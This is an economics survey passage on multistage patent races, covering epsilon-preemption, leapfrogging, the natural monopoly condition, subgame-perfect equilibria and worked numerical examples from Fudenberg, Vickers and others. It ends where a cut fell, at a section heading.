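# Leads, leapfrogging and epsilon-preemption in multistage patent races

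## Patent races and what it means to be ahead

A patent race is a contest in which several competitors, usually firms, work towards the same discovery and the first to make it takes most or all of the reward. A patent is the standard example of such a reward because it gives one inventor an exclusive right, so second place may be worth nothing. Economists use the same models for any market in which the first entrant earns a large premium. The theory grew quickly in the years around 1980, and much of the work since then concerns what happens once one competitor gets ahead. In some models the rival gives up immediately, while in others it stays in the race, catches up or overtakes the leader.

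### The parts of a race

Most of the models share a few assumptions. The winner receives a prize worth $V$. Each firm pays a research cost of $c$ per unit of time until it quits or somebody wins. Firms discount the future at a rate $r$, so a prize that arrives $t$ years from now is worth $Ve^{-rt}$ today.

Nobody knows when the discovery will come. Economists describe this uncertainty with a hazard rate, which is the chance per unit of time that a firm makes the discovery, given that it has not yet been made. A constant hazard rate of 0.5 a year means an average wait of two years and a 39 percent chance of success in the first year. A firm whose current hazard rate is $\mu$ expects to earn $\mu V - c$ per unit of time, which can easily be negative early in a project.

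Experience is the stock of past research that determines a competitor's present chance of success. Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues (1983), in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, measured it simply as the total time a firm has spent on research, and let the hazard rate rise with it. A later formula separates past from present more explicitly. Doraszelski (2003), in *An R&D race with knowledge accumulation*, wrote the hazard rate as

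$$h = \lambda u + \gamma z^{\psi},$$

where $u$ is current research effort and $z$ is accumulated knowledge. The weights $\lambda$ and $\gamma$ determine how much each contributes, and $\psi$ determines whether additional knowledge brings growing or shrinking returns. If $\gamma$ is zero, past work has no bearing on the present chance of success.

### Races in which nobody can be ahead

The early models in effect set $\gamma$ to zero. In Loury's *Market Structure and Innovation* (1979), each firm makes a single investment at the outset, which sets a constant hazard rate $h$ for the rest of the race. The chance that the firm has succeeded by date $t$ is then $1-e^{-ht}$. This exponential distribution is "memoryless", which means that however long a firm has waited, the remaining wait has the same distribution as at the start. Past research therefore doesn't improve a firm's chances, just as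 losing lottery tickets don't improve the odds on the next one.

Suppose two firms each have a hazard rate of 0.5 a year, and one starts a year before the other. The early starter's only advantage is a 39 percent chance of winning during that year. If the year passes without a discovery, each firm faces an average wait of two years for its own success, each has an even chance of winning, and (if both pay $c$ as they go) each values the race at $(hV-c)/(r+2h)$. The early starter's extra year of work does not change any of these numbers. A firm with a higher hazard rate would be more likely to win, with a probability equal to its share of the combined hazard rate, but that probability would stay the same for as long as the contest lasted. Fudenberg and colleagues concluded that such a contest is not really a race. Grossman and Shapiro (1985), in *Dynamic R&D Competition*, likewise described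 these as contests in which "all firms are equally placed until the competition is (suddenly) over".

The early authors were mostly after something else, namely whether more rivals means more research. Loury found that each firm invests less as the number of firms grows, although the first discovery still comes sooner. Lee and Wilde (1980), in *Market Structure and Innovation*, changed the way firms pay. In their version a firm spends at a rate $x$ until somebody succeeds, on top of a fixed entry cost $F$, and its expected profit against rivals with a combined hazard rate of $a$ is

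$$\frac{Vh-x}{a+h+r}-F.$$

This reverses Loury's result, and each firm now spends more when it has more rivals. The formula shows why. A faster rival reduces a firm's expected total research cost as well as its expected prize, because the firm stops paying sooner.

Reinganum (1982), in *A Dynamic Game of R and D*, let firms vary their spending over time. Her firms accumulate knowledge, but each new unit is equally likely to bring success, so a firm's hazard rate depends only on how fast it is currently learning. In equilibrium, the firms speed up together as they approach the date at which they would abandon the project, regardless of how much each has learned.

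*Uncertainty, Industrial Structure, and the Speed of R&D* (Dasgupta and Stiglitz, 1980) is harder to classify, because Fudenberg and colleagues cite it both for memoryless competition and for a race without uncertainty, in which a tiny advantage lets one firm keep the others out. The memoryless assumption also appears in later work. In Hopenhayn and Squintani's study of how patents affect the timing of disclosure, each firm makes no progress until a breakthrough arrives at an exponentially distributed time.

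### When the prize pays for only one

A lead can drive a rival out only if the prize is too small to support everybody. The natural monopoly condition makes this precise: the prize pays for one competitor's research to the end, but not for two who both start from nothing and never quit. Writing $\mu(t)$ for the hazard rate of a firm that has done research for a time $t$, Fudenberg and colleagues express the two halves of the condition as

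$$\int_0^\infty e^{-rt-\int_0^t \mu(\tau)\,d\tau}\,[\mu(t)V-c]\,dt>0,$$

$$\int_0^\infty e^{-rt-2\int_0^t \mu(\tau)\,d\tau}\,[\mu(t)V-c]\,dt<0.$$

The square bracket is the expected profit per unit of time. The exponential in front of it discounts that profit and multiplies it by the chance that the race is still running at time $t$. The two lines differ only in the factor of 2. With two firms the race tends to end earlier, so each firm is less likely to reach the later, profitable years that would repay its early losses.

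If the second inequality fails because two firms can both make money, each stays in the race regardless of what the other does, so a lead does not drive either firm out.

With a constant hazard rate, the two integrals are $(\mu V-c)/(r+\mu)$ and $(\mu V-c)/(r+2\mu)$. These have the same sign, so a memoryless race with only running costs cannot satisfy the condition. An entry cost like Lee and Wilde's can make entry profitable for only one firm at the start, but a firm that has already paid it has no reason to drop out. The condition requires a hazard rate that rises with experience, from a level at which research loses money to one at which it earns money.

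Suppose the prize is worth 100, research costs 20 a year, and there is no discounting. The first two years of research are preparation, with no chance of a discovery, and after that each firm's hazard rate of discovery is 0.5 a year. A firm on its own pays 40 for the preparation and, on average, another 40 for a two-year search, so its expected profit is 20. If two firms start together and never quit, each still pays 40 for the preparation. With both searching, the search lasts only a year on average and costs each of them 20. Each has an even chance at the prize, worth 50, so each has an expected loss of 10, and one of them ought to leave.

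### Commitments and empty threats

Which firm leaves the race depends on whether firms can commit to a plan in advance. In an "open-loop" game, each firm commits at the start to a full spending plan. In a "closed-loop" game, each firm chooses a rule for what to do at every position the race might reach, so it can react to its rival. The distinction does not matter in the memoryless race. Reinganum showed that the closed-loop equilibrium there consists of plans that depend only on time, because neither firm has any reason to react to accumulated knowledge. She noted that this result would not generalise to other distributions.

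The distinction matters a great deal once experience counts. The usual solution concept is the Nash equilibrium, in which every player's strategy is a best reply to the others'. Suppose that, in the numerical case, one firm has a month's head start and the follower announces that it will continue until the discovery is made, no matter what. If the leader believes this, it expects to lose about 7 by staying (counting from the moment the follower enters), so it quits. The follower then has the race to itself and expects to make 20. Neither wants to change its plan given the other's, so this is a Nash equilibrium in which the follower scares off the leader. Fudenberg and colleagues point out that open-loop models allow this outcome.

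But the threat is empty, because if the leader ignored it and stayed in for good, the follower would lose about 11 by carrying it out and nothing further by quitting. Reinhard Selten's subgame-perfect equilibrium rules out such threats by requiring each strategy to be the best reply to the others from every point the race could reach, including points that nobody expects to reach. As Mäler explained in the *Award ceremony speech* for the 1994 economics prize that Selten shared, a threat is often empty because the player who made it would not want to carry it out when the time came. Without this requirement, almost any firm could drive out almost any other by sounding determined, and a theory of leads could explain little about the effect of being ahead.

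### Three ways to measure a lead

The leader is the competitor with more relevant progress at a given moment, and the follower is the one with less. There are at least three ways to measure that progress.

One way to measure a lead is to count completed steps. This suits a multistage race, in which the first competitor to complete a series of steps wins. Grossman and Shapiro's race has two stages, which they suggest thinking of as research and development, and a firm leads if it has finished the first stage and its rival has not. A second way is to compare the expected time each competitor still needs. Fudenberg and colleagues define being behind this way, on the condition that both firms incur the same costs. Without that condition, a firm could fall "behind" just by easing off for a month. A third measure is the probability of winning.

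In simple cases, the firm that has completed more steps also has the shorter expected time to finish and the higher probability of winning. Suppose every step has the same constant hazard rate for both firms, and firm A needs one more breakthrough while firm B needs two. A's expected time to finish is half of B's, and A wins with probability three quarters, since B can win only by making both of the next two breakthroughs.

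The measures can disagree when the firms follow different routes. Suppose each firm has two steps to complete. A has completed its first, and its second requires a breakthrough that has a constant hazard rate and takes 12 months on average. B has completed neither, but both of its steps are routine engineering that will take exactly five months each. A leads in steps completed, while B has the shorter expected time to finish, at 10 months against A's 12. Yet A is more likely to win, because the chance that its breakthrough arrives within 10 months is $1-e^{-10/12}$, or about 57 percent. The possibility of very long delays raises A's average, but A loses if it takes more than 10 months, no matter how much more.

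The different measures of who is ahead can give different predictions about who quits. Fudenberg and colleagues argue that, when the prize cannot support both firms, a follower with no hope of becoming the favourite will drop out, even if its chance of winning is nearly as good as the leader's. For the same reason, they use the word "leapfrogging" only when a follower overtakes the leader in accumulated progress. In their basic model, a late starter that stayed in the race could make a lucky discovery and win at any moment without ever having been ahead.

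### What a lead might do

In the most extreme case, epsilon-preemption, an arbitrarily small lead makes the follower drop out at once. The leader then has little pressure to hurry. In Harris and Vickers (1985), *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race*, the winner often behaves exactly as it would with no rival.

Increasing dominance is a milder possibility, in which the follower may stay in the race but the leader works harder and the gap tends to grow. Grossman and Shapiro found that the leader always outspends the follower in their two-stage race. Harris and Vickers (1987), in *Racing with Uncertainty*, found that the leader also makes more effort in a contest where only the gap between the competitors matters. Liu (2023), in *Hail Mary Pass*, still names epsilon-preemption and increasing dominance as the two main outcomes in this literature.

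The opposite pattern is action-reaction, in which the follower works harder than the leader and the lead tends to alternate. Vickers (1986), in *The evolution of market structure when there is a sequence of innovations*, asked whether action-reaction or increasing dominance occurs in industries where one innovation follows another. Rasmusen (1989), in *A Theory of Rivalry*, called this question the "Avis Question", after the car-rental company, and warned that answering it for one model is useless unless the model isolates a particular effect of rivalry.

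Doraszelski notes that researchers define these terms differently. He applies them only to effort, so the leader invests more than the follower under increasing dominance and less under action-reaction. Other definitions also cover what happens to the gap, which does not depend on effort alone. A follower can invest more than the leader and still fall further behind through bad luck.

Doraszelski thinks followers often fight back, and one of his examples is the sequencing of the human genome. When Celera Genomics challenged the Human Genome Project in 1998, the Project moved its target date from 2005 to 2003 and sharply increased its pace. Celera, which had started as the underdog, completed a draft in 2000 and, by Doraszelski's account, won.

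## Epsilon-preemption: when the smallest lead ends the race

Celera began the genome race behind and stayed in it. In the first of the 1983 models by Fudenberg and colleagues, an equally efficient firm in that position would never have started. Their Proposition 1 assumes that two firms have the same research technology and work at the same fixed pace, that the prize satisfies the natural monopoly condition, and that firm one enters before firm two. Whatever the length of the head start, the race then has exactly one subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which firm one does research until it makes the discovery and firm two drops out immediately.

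The discovery date is still random, so firm two could win if it stayed in the race. It quits because its chance of winning is too small to justify the cost of continuing.

### An example with a one-period lead

Suppose the prize is worth 6 and research costs 1 per period. A firm cannot make the discovery in its first two periods of work and has a 1/2 chance in each period after that. If both firms succeed in the same period, they split the prize. The firms do not discount future payoffs.

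Take a lone firm first. Once it has finished the two preparatory periods, the value $S_1$ of its search satisfies

$$S_1=-1+\tfrac12\cdot 6+\tfrac12 S_1,$$

which gives $S_1=4$. Preparation costs 2, so the whole project is worth 2.

If two firms start together and never quit, then in each period of the search there is a 3/4 chance that at least one of them succeeds, and each can expect half the prize. The value of the search to each firm satisfies

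$$S_2=-1+\tfrac34\cdot 3+\tfrac14 S_2,$$

so $S_2=5/3$. After paying 2 for preparation, each firm loses 1/3 on average. The prize pays for one firm but not for two.

Now let firm two start one period late. When the leader is ready to search, the follower still has one period of preparation left. During that period it pays 1, and half the time the leader ends the race. Otherwise the two go on to search on equal terms, which is worth 5/3 to each. The follower therefore expects

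$$-1+\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac53=-\tfrac16.$$

A follower that got this far would quit. It would have paid 1 for the first period of preparation and gained nothing, so it never enters. If it entered anyway and stayed to the end, it would win one time in four (counting a tie as half a win) and lose 7/6 on average.

Here the leader would earn 5/6 on average even against a rival that never quit, so no threat from the follower could make it drop out. With a shorter lead, both firms may expect to lose money if neither quits, and it takes a longer argument to show which of them does.

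### Which firm breaks even first

Fudenberg and colleagues make that argument with a breakeven curve. If a rival has experience $\omega$, a firm needs experience $\Omega(\omega)$ to expect exactly zero profit when both continue until the discovery. This requirement rises with the rival's experience, but by a smaller amount. While both firms work, their experience grows at the same rate, so the gap between them stays fixed. The leader therefore reaches its breakeven level before the follower reaches its own.

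The earlier case with a prize of 100 and two years of preparation shows how this works. The hazard rate in that case jumps when preparation ends, whereas the proposition has it rise continuously, but the reasoning is the same. Two equal firms would each break even after six months of work. If one has a month's head start, it breaks even after about 5.3 months of work, while the follower doesn't break even until the leader has been working for about 7.7 months.

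Once the leader breaks even, it will stay no matter what the follower does. The follower then quits immediately, because its alternatives are worse. If it stays until the discovery, it loses about 4 on average. If it stays for a while and quits later, it bears the early losses of research without reaching the later profits.

At a slightly earlier date, the leader would lose money if it had to share the race to the end. But it knows that its rival is about to leave and that it will soon have the race to itself, so it stays. The follower knows this, and would rather leave now than pay for a few more days. The same reasoning applies at every earlier date, back to the day the follower would have entered.

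The formal proof reaches the same conclusion by contradiction. Suppose the leader might quit at some point, and consider the last date at which it might. After that date, the follower faces a rival that never quits and has a higher hazard rate at every moment. If the leader is willing to quit at that date, the follower must be strictly worse off staying, so it leaves for certain. But then the leader would not have quit just before that date, because it was about to gain a monopoly.

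### What the argument assumes

The proof relies on five premises.

- **Two firms cannot both profit.** This is the second half of the natural monopoly condition.
- **The leader can guarantee that it stays ahead.** In Proposition 1 the fixed pace ensures this, since a late starter can't speed up.
- **Each firm sees the other's position and any decision to quit.** Otherwise the leader couldn't count on the follower to recognise when it had lost, and the follower couldn't count on the leader to react.
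- **Each firm knows that the other is rational, and knows that the other knows this.** The leader endures its early losses only because it expects the follower to work through the same calculation.
- **Quitting is final.** Fudenberg and colleagues concede that this may look unnecessary, because a firm that pauses only weakens its position. They don't need it when time comes in discrete periods and the race has a fixed end. In an open-ended race it rules out equilibria that firms could otherwise support with threats or promises about coming back.

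Randomness is missing from the list, and the first results of this kind came from races without any.

### Races as auctions

*Patent Races and Market Structure* (Vickers, 1985) describes these earlier models as bidding games in which the firm that commits the most money to research innovates first. In the version by Dasgupta and Stiglitz, every firm pays its bid whether or not it wins. If equal firms bid simultaneously, no fixed set of bids can be an equilibrium, because a losing bidder would always rather bid slightly more than the winner or nothing. Dasgupta and Stiglitz therefore let an active firm commit first. It bids the full value of the prize, and the other firms bid zero. Only one firm does research, as in Proposition 1, but here the possibility of entry eliminates its profit.

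Gilbert and Newbery (1982), in *Preemptive Patenting and the Persistence of Monopoly*, applied the auction idea to a monopolist whose market a newcomer can enter by winning a patent. Suppose profits are worth 10 to the monopolist if it keeps the market to itself, and 4 to each firm if they share it. The newcomer will bid up to 4. The monopolist would lose 6 if the newcomer won, so it will bid up to 6 and take the patent. The monopolist outbids the newcomer whenever a monopoly earns more than two competing firms earn together, even if the difference is tiny. Because its advantage is a stronger incentive, it could preempt a rival that has made exactly the same technical progress.

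The result is fairly fragile, though. Vickers shows that when a newcomer can enter through any one of $N$ patents, the monopolist has to win them all, which pays only if its potential loss exceeds $N$ times the newcomer's potential gain. With two patents in the numerical case, the monopolist would have to spend 8 to protect 6. The order of moves also matters when both firms must pay their bids. If the monopolist goes first, it must spend 4 to keep the newcomer out. If the newcomer goes first, it doesn't bid, and the monopolist wins for almost nothing. Vickers found it unfortunate that moving second is an advantage in a model of a race.

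The prediction reversed for radical innovations when Reinganum made the discovery date uncertain in 1983. A monopolist still earning money from its old product has less reason to hurry, so the challenger invests more and is more likely to win. Gilbert and Newbery replied that the order of moves, rather than uncertainty, explained the difference, and Vickers largely agreed.

### The alternating-move race

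A firm that makes a single bid cannot respond as the race unfolds. In Harris and Vickers's 1985 model, two players take turns. Each starts some distance from a finishing line and decides on every turn how much to spend on moving closer. Both can see everything, nothing is random, and the first to cross the line wins.

Osborne (2004), in *Extensive Games with Perfect Information*, works through a small version of the race. On each turn a player can stay put for free, take one step at a cost of 1, or take two steps at a cost of 4. The prize is worth between 6 and 7 to each player. A player with no rival would take one step at a time, since taking two at once costs twice as much per step.

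If both players are within two steps of the finish line, whoever moves first finishes immediately. Now suppose player 1 is two steps away and player 2 is three. Player 2 can't finish in one turn, and if it moves closer, player 1 will respond by finishing. Player 2 would waste its money by moving, so it stays where it is. Player 1 can then safely advance one step at a time. The outcomes from positions further back follow from these cases, and the table shows who wins from each position.

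| Player 1's distance | Player 2 at 1–2 steps | Player 2 at 3–4 steps | Player 2 at 5 steps | Player 2 at 6 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 steps | first to move | player 1 | player 1 | player 1 |
| 3–4 steps | player 2 | first to move | player 1 | player 1 |
| 5 steps | player 2 | player 2 | first to move | player 1 |
| 6 steps | player 2 | player 2 | player 2 | first to move |

A player more than six steps from the finish never moves, because even an unopposed run would cost more than the prize. From any position, only one player ever moves. The rival makes that player hurry only from a few starting points where the two are close together, and only on its first turn.

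The loser does not move because the winner can credibly threaten to speed up if challenged. Suppose both players are four steps away and player 1 moves first. It takes two steps, for 4, and plans to walk the rest. If player 2 unexpectedly took two steps as well, player 1 would pay another 4 to finish at once, for a total of 8 on a prize worth less than 7. It would do so because the first 4 is already spent, and stopping would mean losing 4 instead of between 1 and 2.

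Harris and Vickers find the safe positions from a sequence of critical distances $C_0, C_1, C_2,\dots$ for each player. Let $w(a)$ be the progress that spending $a$ buys in one turn, $F(X)$ the value of running alone from distance $X$, and $\rho$ the discount factor between a player's turns. Starting from $C_0=0$, and for as long as the sequence keeps rising,

$$C_n=C_{n-1}+w\big(\rho F(C_{n-1})\big).$$

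To reach a safe point, a player would pay at most what the rest of the race would be worth to it from there. The critical distance $C_n$ is the furthest distance from which that sum will get it there in one turn. In Osborne's version, where progress comes in whole steps, the critical distances are 2, 4, 5 and 6. If the rival's sequence is $D_n$, a player at distance $X$ is safe from a rival at distance $Y$ whenever $X\le C_n$ and $Y>D_n$ for some $n$. When both players lie between the same pair of critical distances, the first to move wins. Harris and Vickers call this position a "trigger zone".

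So a small lead isn't always enough in this race. Within a trigger zone, a player two steps from the finish line who has the next turn beats a player one step away. But as the time between turns shrinks, a player can cover less ground before its rival responds, and under fairly mild conditions on $w$ the trigger zones shrink to a single curve. For identical players, that curve is the line of equal distances, so any lead decides the race and epsilon-preemption holds again.

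### When the firms differ

Harris and Vickers allow the players in their race to differ, and unequal costs or valuations matter a great deal. A small lead decides the race only because the firms are otherwise identical.

In the example of the one-month head start, suppose the follower pays 18 a year for research and the leader pays 20. Both still expect to lose money if neither quits, but the follower now breaks even about 4.5 months into the leader's work, before the leader does at 5.3 months. The same backward induction applies with the roles swapped, so the leader quits. If the follower's costs were 15 a year, it would make a profit even against a leader that stayed to the end. A month's lead in a project that takes years is therefore worth less than a 10 percent cost advantage.

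Valuations work in a similar way. In an example that Vickers solves, spending $a$ buys progress of $a^\eta$, where $\eta$ is less than 1, so that rushing is inefficient. When both players have the same discount rate, the boundary between their safe regions is

$$Y=\left(\frac{V_B}{V_A}\right)^{\eta}X,$$

where $X$ and $Y$ are the distances that players A and B still have to cover. If $\eta$ is 1/3 and B values the prize twice as much as A does, B wins even if it has up to 26 percent further to go. Vickers suggests that established firms often have this kind of advantage. A firm that already has a sales network, for instance, gains more from a new product than a newcomer that would have to build one.

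Even with differences like these, one firm still gives up immediately, but the differences affect which firm it is. An observer who measured only technical progress would sometimes see the apparent leader withdraw.

### A larger prize

Preemption can still occur over a range of larger prizes, but it requires more than a trivial lead. If the prize in the first example is worth 8 instead of 6, two firms that start together earn 2/3 each, so neither has a reason to leave, and a trivial lead by one would not drive the other out. A firm that starts a full period late would lose 2/3 on average, so it stays out. It enters only if the prize is worth more than about 10.7.

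### Doubts about the rival

The premise about mutual knowledge seems the hardest to satisfy in practice. Fudenberg and colleagues point out that once firms can differ in efficiency, one can no longer reasonably assume that each knows the other's payoffs. Both may then compete for a while, until the less efficient or less motivated firm drops out. Osborne similarly suggests that a player who doesn't know its rival's costs may think it has a fair chance of winning, and stay active until the rival's behaviour persuades it otherwise.

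The first example shows roughly how much doubt this takes. Suppose the follower thinks the leader might be short of money and might quit on seeing a rival start work. The follower can find out by entering for one period. If the leader stays, the follower quits and has lost 1. If the leader leaves, the follower has the race to itself and ends up with 2 on average. Entry is therefore worth trying if the follower thinks the chance of the leader leaving is above one in three.

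To deter a challenger, a leader may need to be able to borrow more than it expects to spend. In Osborne's race, suppose both players are three steps from the finish and player 1 moves first. Player 1 expects to take one step at a time and spend 3 in total. But if player 2 challenged it after the first step, player 1 would need to take two steps at once, which would bring its total spending to 5. If player 1 can't borrow more than 3, it can't carry out a threat to respond this way, even though it can fund the race it expects to run.

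The leader's doubts about whether the follower is rational can also help the follower. A leader that knows the follower is rational won't believe its vow never to quit, but a leader with doubts might believe it and leave the race. Even a perfectly rational follower can therefore gain from looking stubborn.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, find that doubts about a rival's rationality can lead to disaster in a different sort of race. Two firms, with AI developers as the motivating case, choose when to stop advancing a technology that might cause a disaster. If both are known to be rational and see each other's decisions immediately, backward induction limits how far they take the technology. But if each firm notices a rival's stop only after a delay, and suspects strongly enough that the other may be a type that never stops, then in every equilibrium both race until the disaster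 arrives. Neither firm is trying to preempt the other, so this is not a direct test of Proposition 1, but it suggests that conclusions drawn from backward induction can depend heavily on what each side believes about the other.

### A follower that could pull ahead

In Proposition 1 the follower can win but can never take the lead in experience. Liu studies almost the reverse case. In Liu's basic model only the current leader can make the discovery, but each firm can switch from a steady line of research to a risky one, which might carry it past its rival or leave it further back. The follower takes the risky line, even when it is slower on average than the steady one, and stays in the race until the gap reaches a certain size. As the risk shrinks to zero, so does the largest gap at which the follower stays in, and epsilon-preemption returns.

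Together with the first example, where a follower with a one-in-four chance of winning stays out, this is good evidence that followers stay in mainly because of the prospect of taking the lead. That prospect can also come from a lucky breakthrough in a race with several stages, or from progress that the follower's rival can't yet see.

### Three or more racers

Proposition 1 covers only two firms. Vickers notes that the theorem for the alternating-move race extends straightforwardly to any number of players, and that at most one player stays active after the others give up. What follows about races with random discovery is an inference from the two-firm argument.

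If the firms are equally efficient and the prize pays for only one, every firm behind the leader should quit, for the same reason that a single follower would. If the prize pays for two firms but not for three, the firm in third place should be the one under pressure to quit. A prize of 8 in the first example fits this case, since two firms that start together earn 2/3 each, while three would lose about 0.48 each. The two could race to the end, while a third firm that started a period later would stay out. The gap between second and third place could therefore decide who quits, while a small gap between first and second would drive nobody out.

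## Leapfrogging when progress comes in discrete stages

In Proposition 1, both firms gain experience at the same steady pace, so the follower cannot take the lead. In their second model, Fudenberg and colleagues allow the follower to overtake by splitting the research into two stages. A firm must make a preliminary invention, such as the concept behind a research programme, before it can work on a patentable design. Chance determines when each stage ends, so the firm that has done less research may still reach the second stage first.

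The rest of the set-up is close to that of Proposition 1, including the fixed pace and the natural monopoly condition. Each firm learns immediately when its rival makes the preliminary invention. In the main version, a firm's chance of making that invention rises with the time it has spent on the first stage, while the hazard rate in the second stage is a constant $\theta$.

### What the second stage is worth

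Take the running cost $c$ to be the same in both stages. A firm that has the second stage to itself expects to earn

$$M=\frac{\theta V-c}{r+\theta},$$

and if both firms have reached it, each expects

$$W=\frac{\theta V-c}{r+2\theta}.$$

As in any memoryless race with only running costs, the value of racing alone in the second stage has the same sign as the value of racing there against a rival. So if the stage is worth finishing for a firm on its own, it is also worth finishing when both firms are in it, and neither quits. A firm may want to quit only while it is still in the first stage.

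Suppose the prize is worth 5.5, research costs 1 per unit of time, and there is no discounting. The hazard rate is 0.4 in the first stage and 0.5 in the second, and neither rate depends on how long a firm has been working. Then $M$ is 3.5 and $W$ is 1.75.

Once one firm has made the preliminary invention, the other can still catch up, which would be worth 1.75. Its chance of doing so is 0.4 per unit of time, so it would be paying 1 for an expected gain of 0.7. It quits, and its rival goes on alone. Before either firm has passed the first stage, each therefore has a 0.4 chance per unit of time of gaining 3.5, and the same chance of having to leave with nothing. Entering the race is worth

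$$\frac{0.4\times 3.5-1}{0.4+0.4}=0.5$$

to each firm, so both enter.

They do so even though the prize satisfies the natural monopoly condition. A lone firm would make 1 on average. If neither firm ever quit, the first to make the preliminary invention would expect about 2.72 from then on and the other would expect to lose 0.33. At the start, each would then expect

$$\frac{0.4\times(2.72-0.33)-1}{0.8}\approx-0.06.$$

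The race is profitable for both firms because the loser of the first stage stops spending. Two firms together spend twice as fast as one in the first stage, but one of them finishes it in half the time. If the loser then leaves, the two firms spend 4.5 between them on average over the whole race, the same as a lone firm would. If both carry on, the total rises to about 5.6, which is more than the prize.

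### Overtaking the leader and getting lucky

Neither firm is ever behind during the first stage of that example, because past work doesn't affect the hazard rate. In a slightly changed version, the first-stage hazard rate starts at 0.3 and rises to 0.4 after one unit of time. Firm two is then behind if it enters just as firm one reaches the higher rate without having made the preliminary invention. Two firms that started together and never quit would still lose money. But firm two has about a 46 percent chance of making the preliminary invention first and expects a profit of 0.28, so it stays in the race, whereas under Proposition 1 it would have left at once.

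In Proposition 1, a lucky discovery by the follower would end the race, so the leader would never have to reconsider. In the two-stage race, a lucky follower overtakes its rival before the race is over, and the former leader then faces the calculation that the follower faced before. The former leader quits, which raises the value of the follower's breakthrough from 2.72 to 3.5 in the original example. A firm can't win this race from behind, because it must at least draw level by reaching the second stage before it can make the patentable discovery.

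### The three outcomes of Proposition 2

In the general model, a firm that loses the first stage may be close enough to the preliminary invention to stay in the race. It stays only if it has at least $\bar\omega$ units of first-stage experience. In the original example, $\bar\omega$ is infinite because a hazard rate of 0.4 is never high enough to justify staying. If the rate doubled to 0.8 after five units of time, $\bar\omega$ would be about 4.3.

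Proposition 2 states that there is exactly one subgame-perfect equilibrium. The leader does research throughout, unless the follower makes the preliminary invention while the leader's own experience is still below $\bar\omega$. Depending on the costs, the prize and the hazard rates, the follower does one of three things:

- it drops out at the start;
- it does research until the leader's experience reaches $\bar\omega$, and then leaves even if neither firm has made the preliminary invention;
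- it keeps going, and leaves only if the leader makes the preliminary invention before the follower's own experience has reached $\bar\omega$.

Dropping out at the start is epsilon-preemption again, and it can happen when the first stage, treated as a race for a prize of $M$, is a natural monopoly. Suppose that in the original example each firm needed 0.6 units of preparation before it had any chance of the preliminary invention. A lone firm would still make 0.4, but two firms starting together would each lose 0.1, even though the loser of the first stage would quit. The argument of Proposition 1 then applies to the first stage alone, and any head start decides the race.

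The follower leaves halfway, despite having more experience than when it entered, because making the preliminary invention first has become less valuable. Up to that date, the leader would quit if the follower made the invention first. Afterwards, the leader has enough experience to stay, so the follower would have to compete in the second stage against a rival that might catch up. Fudenberg and colleagues compare this with a patent that loses its value when a substitute product arrives.

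They also consider the opposite case, with a constant hazard rate in the first stage and a rising one in the second. Both firms then compete for the preliminary invention, and the loser leaves either immediately or after a fixed time. Chen and Liu (2025) also find a cut-off date in *Chasing Contests*, which studies a race to two breakthroughs with a deadline. The leader starts with one breakthrough but tends to procrastinate, and the follower stops some time before the deadline if it still hasn't made its first.

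### When the loser of the first stage stays

A large enough prize keeps the follower in the race after the preliminary invention. With the hazard rates of the original example, the follower stays if $0.4\,(0.5V-1)$ exceeds its cost of 1, which requires a prize $V$ above 7. Two firms that never quit would both profit from any prize above about 5.6. If the prize is between 5.6 and 7, the loser of the first stage therefore leaves even though both firms could profit from a race in which neither quits.

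Both firms become worse off when the prize rises just above 7. Just below that level, each firm expects a profit of 1.25 at the start, because the winner of the first stage will have no rival in the second. Just above it, the follower stays in the race. It expects almost no profit from doing so, but it greatly reduces the leader's expected profit, and each firm's expected profit at the start falls to 0.69. The prize must reach about 8.1 before each firm again expects 1.25.

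Dosis and Muthoo (2019), in *Experimentation in Dynamic R&D Competition*, found the same kind of drop in a race where one firm's success also tells its rival that the project is feasible. When its rival reaches the second stage, the follower quits if the product's value is low but stays if it is high. The leader's profit falls suddenly at the value where the follower begins to stay. Firms in this model can leave and return at any time, so the follower's withdrawal does not depend on the rule that quitting is final.

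Grossman and Shapiro let firms vary their effort with their position instead of fixing their pace, and also found that a firm may enter a two-stage race and then leave if it falls behind. In their simulations, this was most likely when fixed costs were high, the prize was small or the firms discounted the future heavily.

### How the size of the steps changes a lead

A two-stage race is very coarse, so we can model finer progress by dividing the course into $n$ equal steps. We assume for now that neither firm quits and that each is equally likely to complete the next step. The leader has completed a tenth of the course, and the follower has not completed any steps.

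This is the problem that Pascal and Fermat solved in 1654 for gamblers who wanted to divide the stakes of an interrupted game. If the leader needs $a$ more steps and the follower needs $b$, one of them must win within the next $a+b-1$ completed steps. Suppose the firms always complete all $a+b-1$ steps, even if one has already won, which doesn't change the winner. The follower wins exactly when it completes at least $b$ of them.

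On a course of 10 steps, the leader needs 9 and the follower needs 10, so the follower must win at least 10 of 18 fair coin tosses. The chance of that is

$$\frac12\left(1-\frac{\binom{18}{9}}{2^{18}}\right)\approx 0.41.$$

For longer courses the normal approximation is easier. It gives the follower a chance of

$$1-\Phi\!\left(\frac{b-a}{\sqrt{a+b-1}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution.

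| Steps in the course | Steps left for leader and follower | Follower draws level at some point | Follower wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 and 10 | 81% | 41% |
| 100 | 90 and 100 | 47% | 23% |
| 1,000 | 900 and 1,000 | 2% | 1% |

The follower is always twice as likely to draw level as to win, because it must draw level before it can win, and once level it has an even chance of winning.

The lead is a tenth of the course in every row, so its length in steps grows in proportion to $n$, while the typical effect of luck grows only with the square root of $n$. If the course has 100 times as many steps, the follower has about the same chance when the lead is a tenth as large a share of the course.

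The follower's chance of winning also depends on how much of the race is left. When the leader is 10 steps ahead at the start of a 100-step course, the follower has a 23 percent chance. With the same lead when the leader has 10 steps to go and the follower has 20, the chance is only 3 percent.

The square root also appears in a formula for team sports. Clauset, Kogan and Redner (2015), in *Safe Leads and Lead Changes in Competitive Team Sports*, treat the score difference between evenly matched teams as a random walk. The chance that a lead of $L$ points survives the remaining time $\tau$ without the other team drawing level is then

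$$\operatorname{erf}\!\left(\frac{L}{\sqrt{4D\tau}}\right),$$

where erf is the error function and $D$ measures how quickly the score difference spreads out. In the simplest version, $D$ is the square of the points per score divided by twice the average time between scores. So if two sports produce the same number of points per minute, but one produces them in larger lumps, a given lead is less safe in that one. Clauset and colleagues warn that even this formula can miss part of the effect. American football mixes scores of 3 and 7 points, and averaging them understates the chance that a few large scores will wipe out a lead that looked safe.

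### Why fine steps bring epsilon-preemption back

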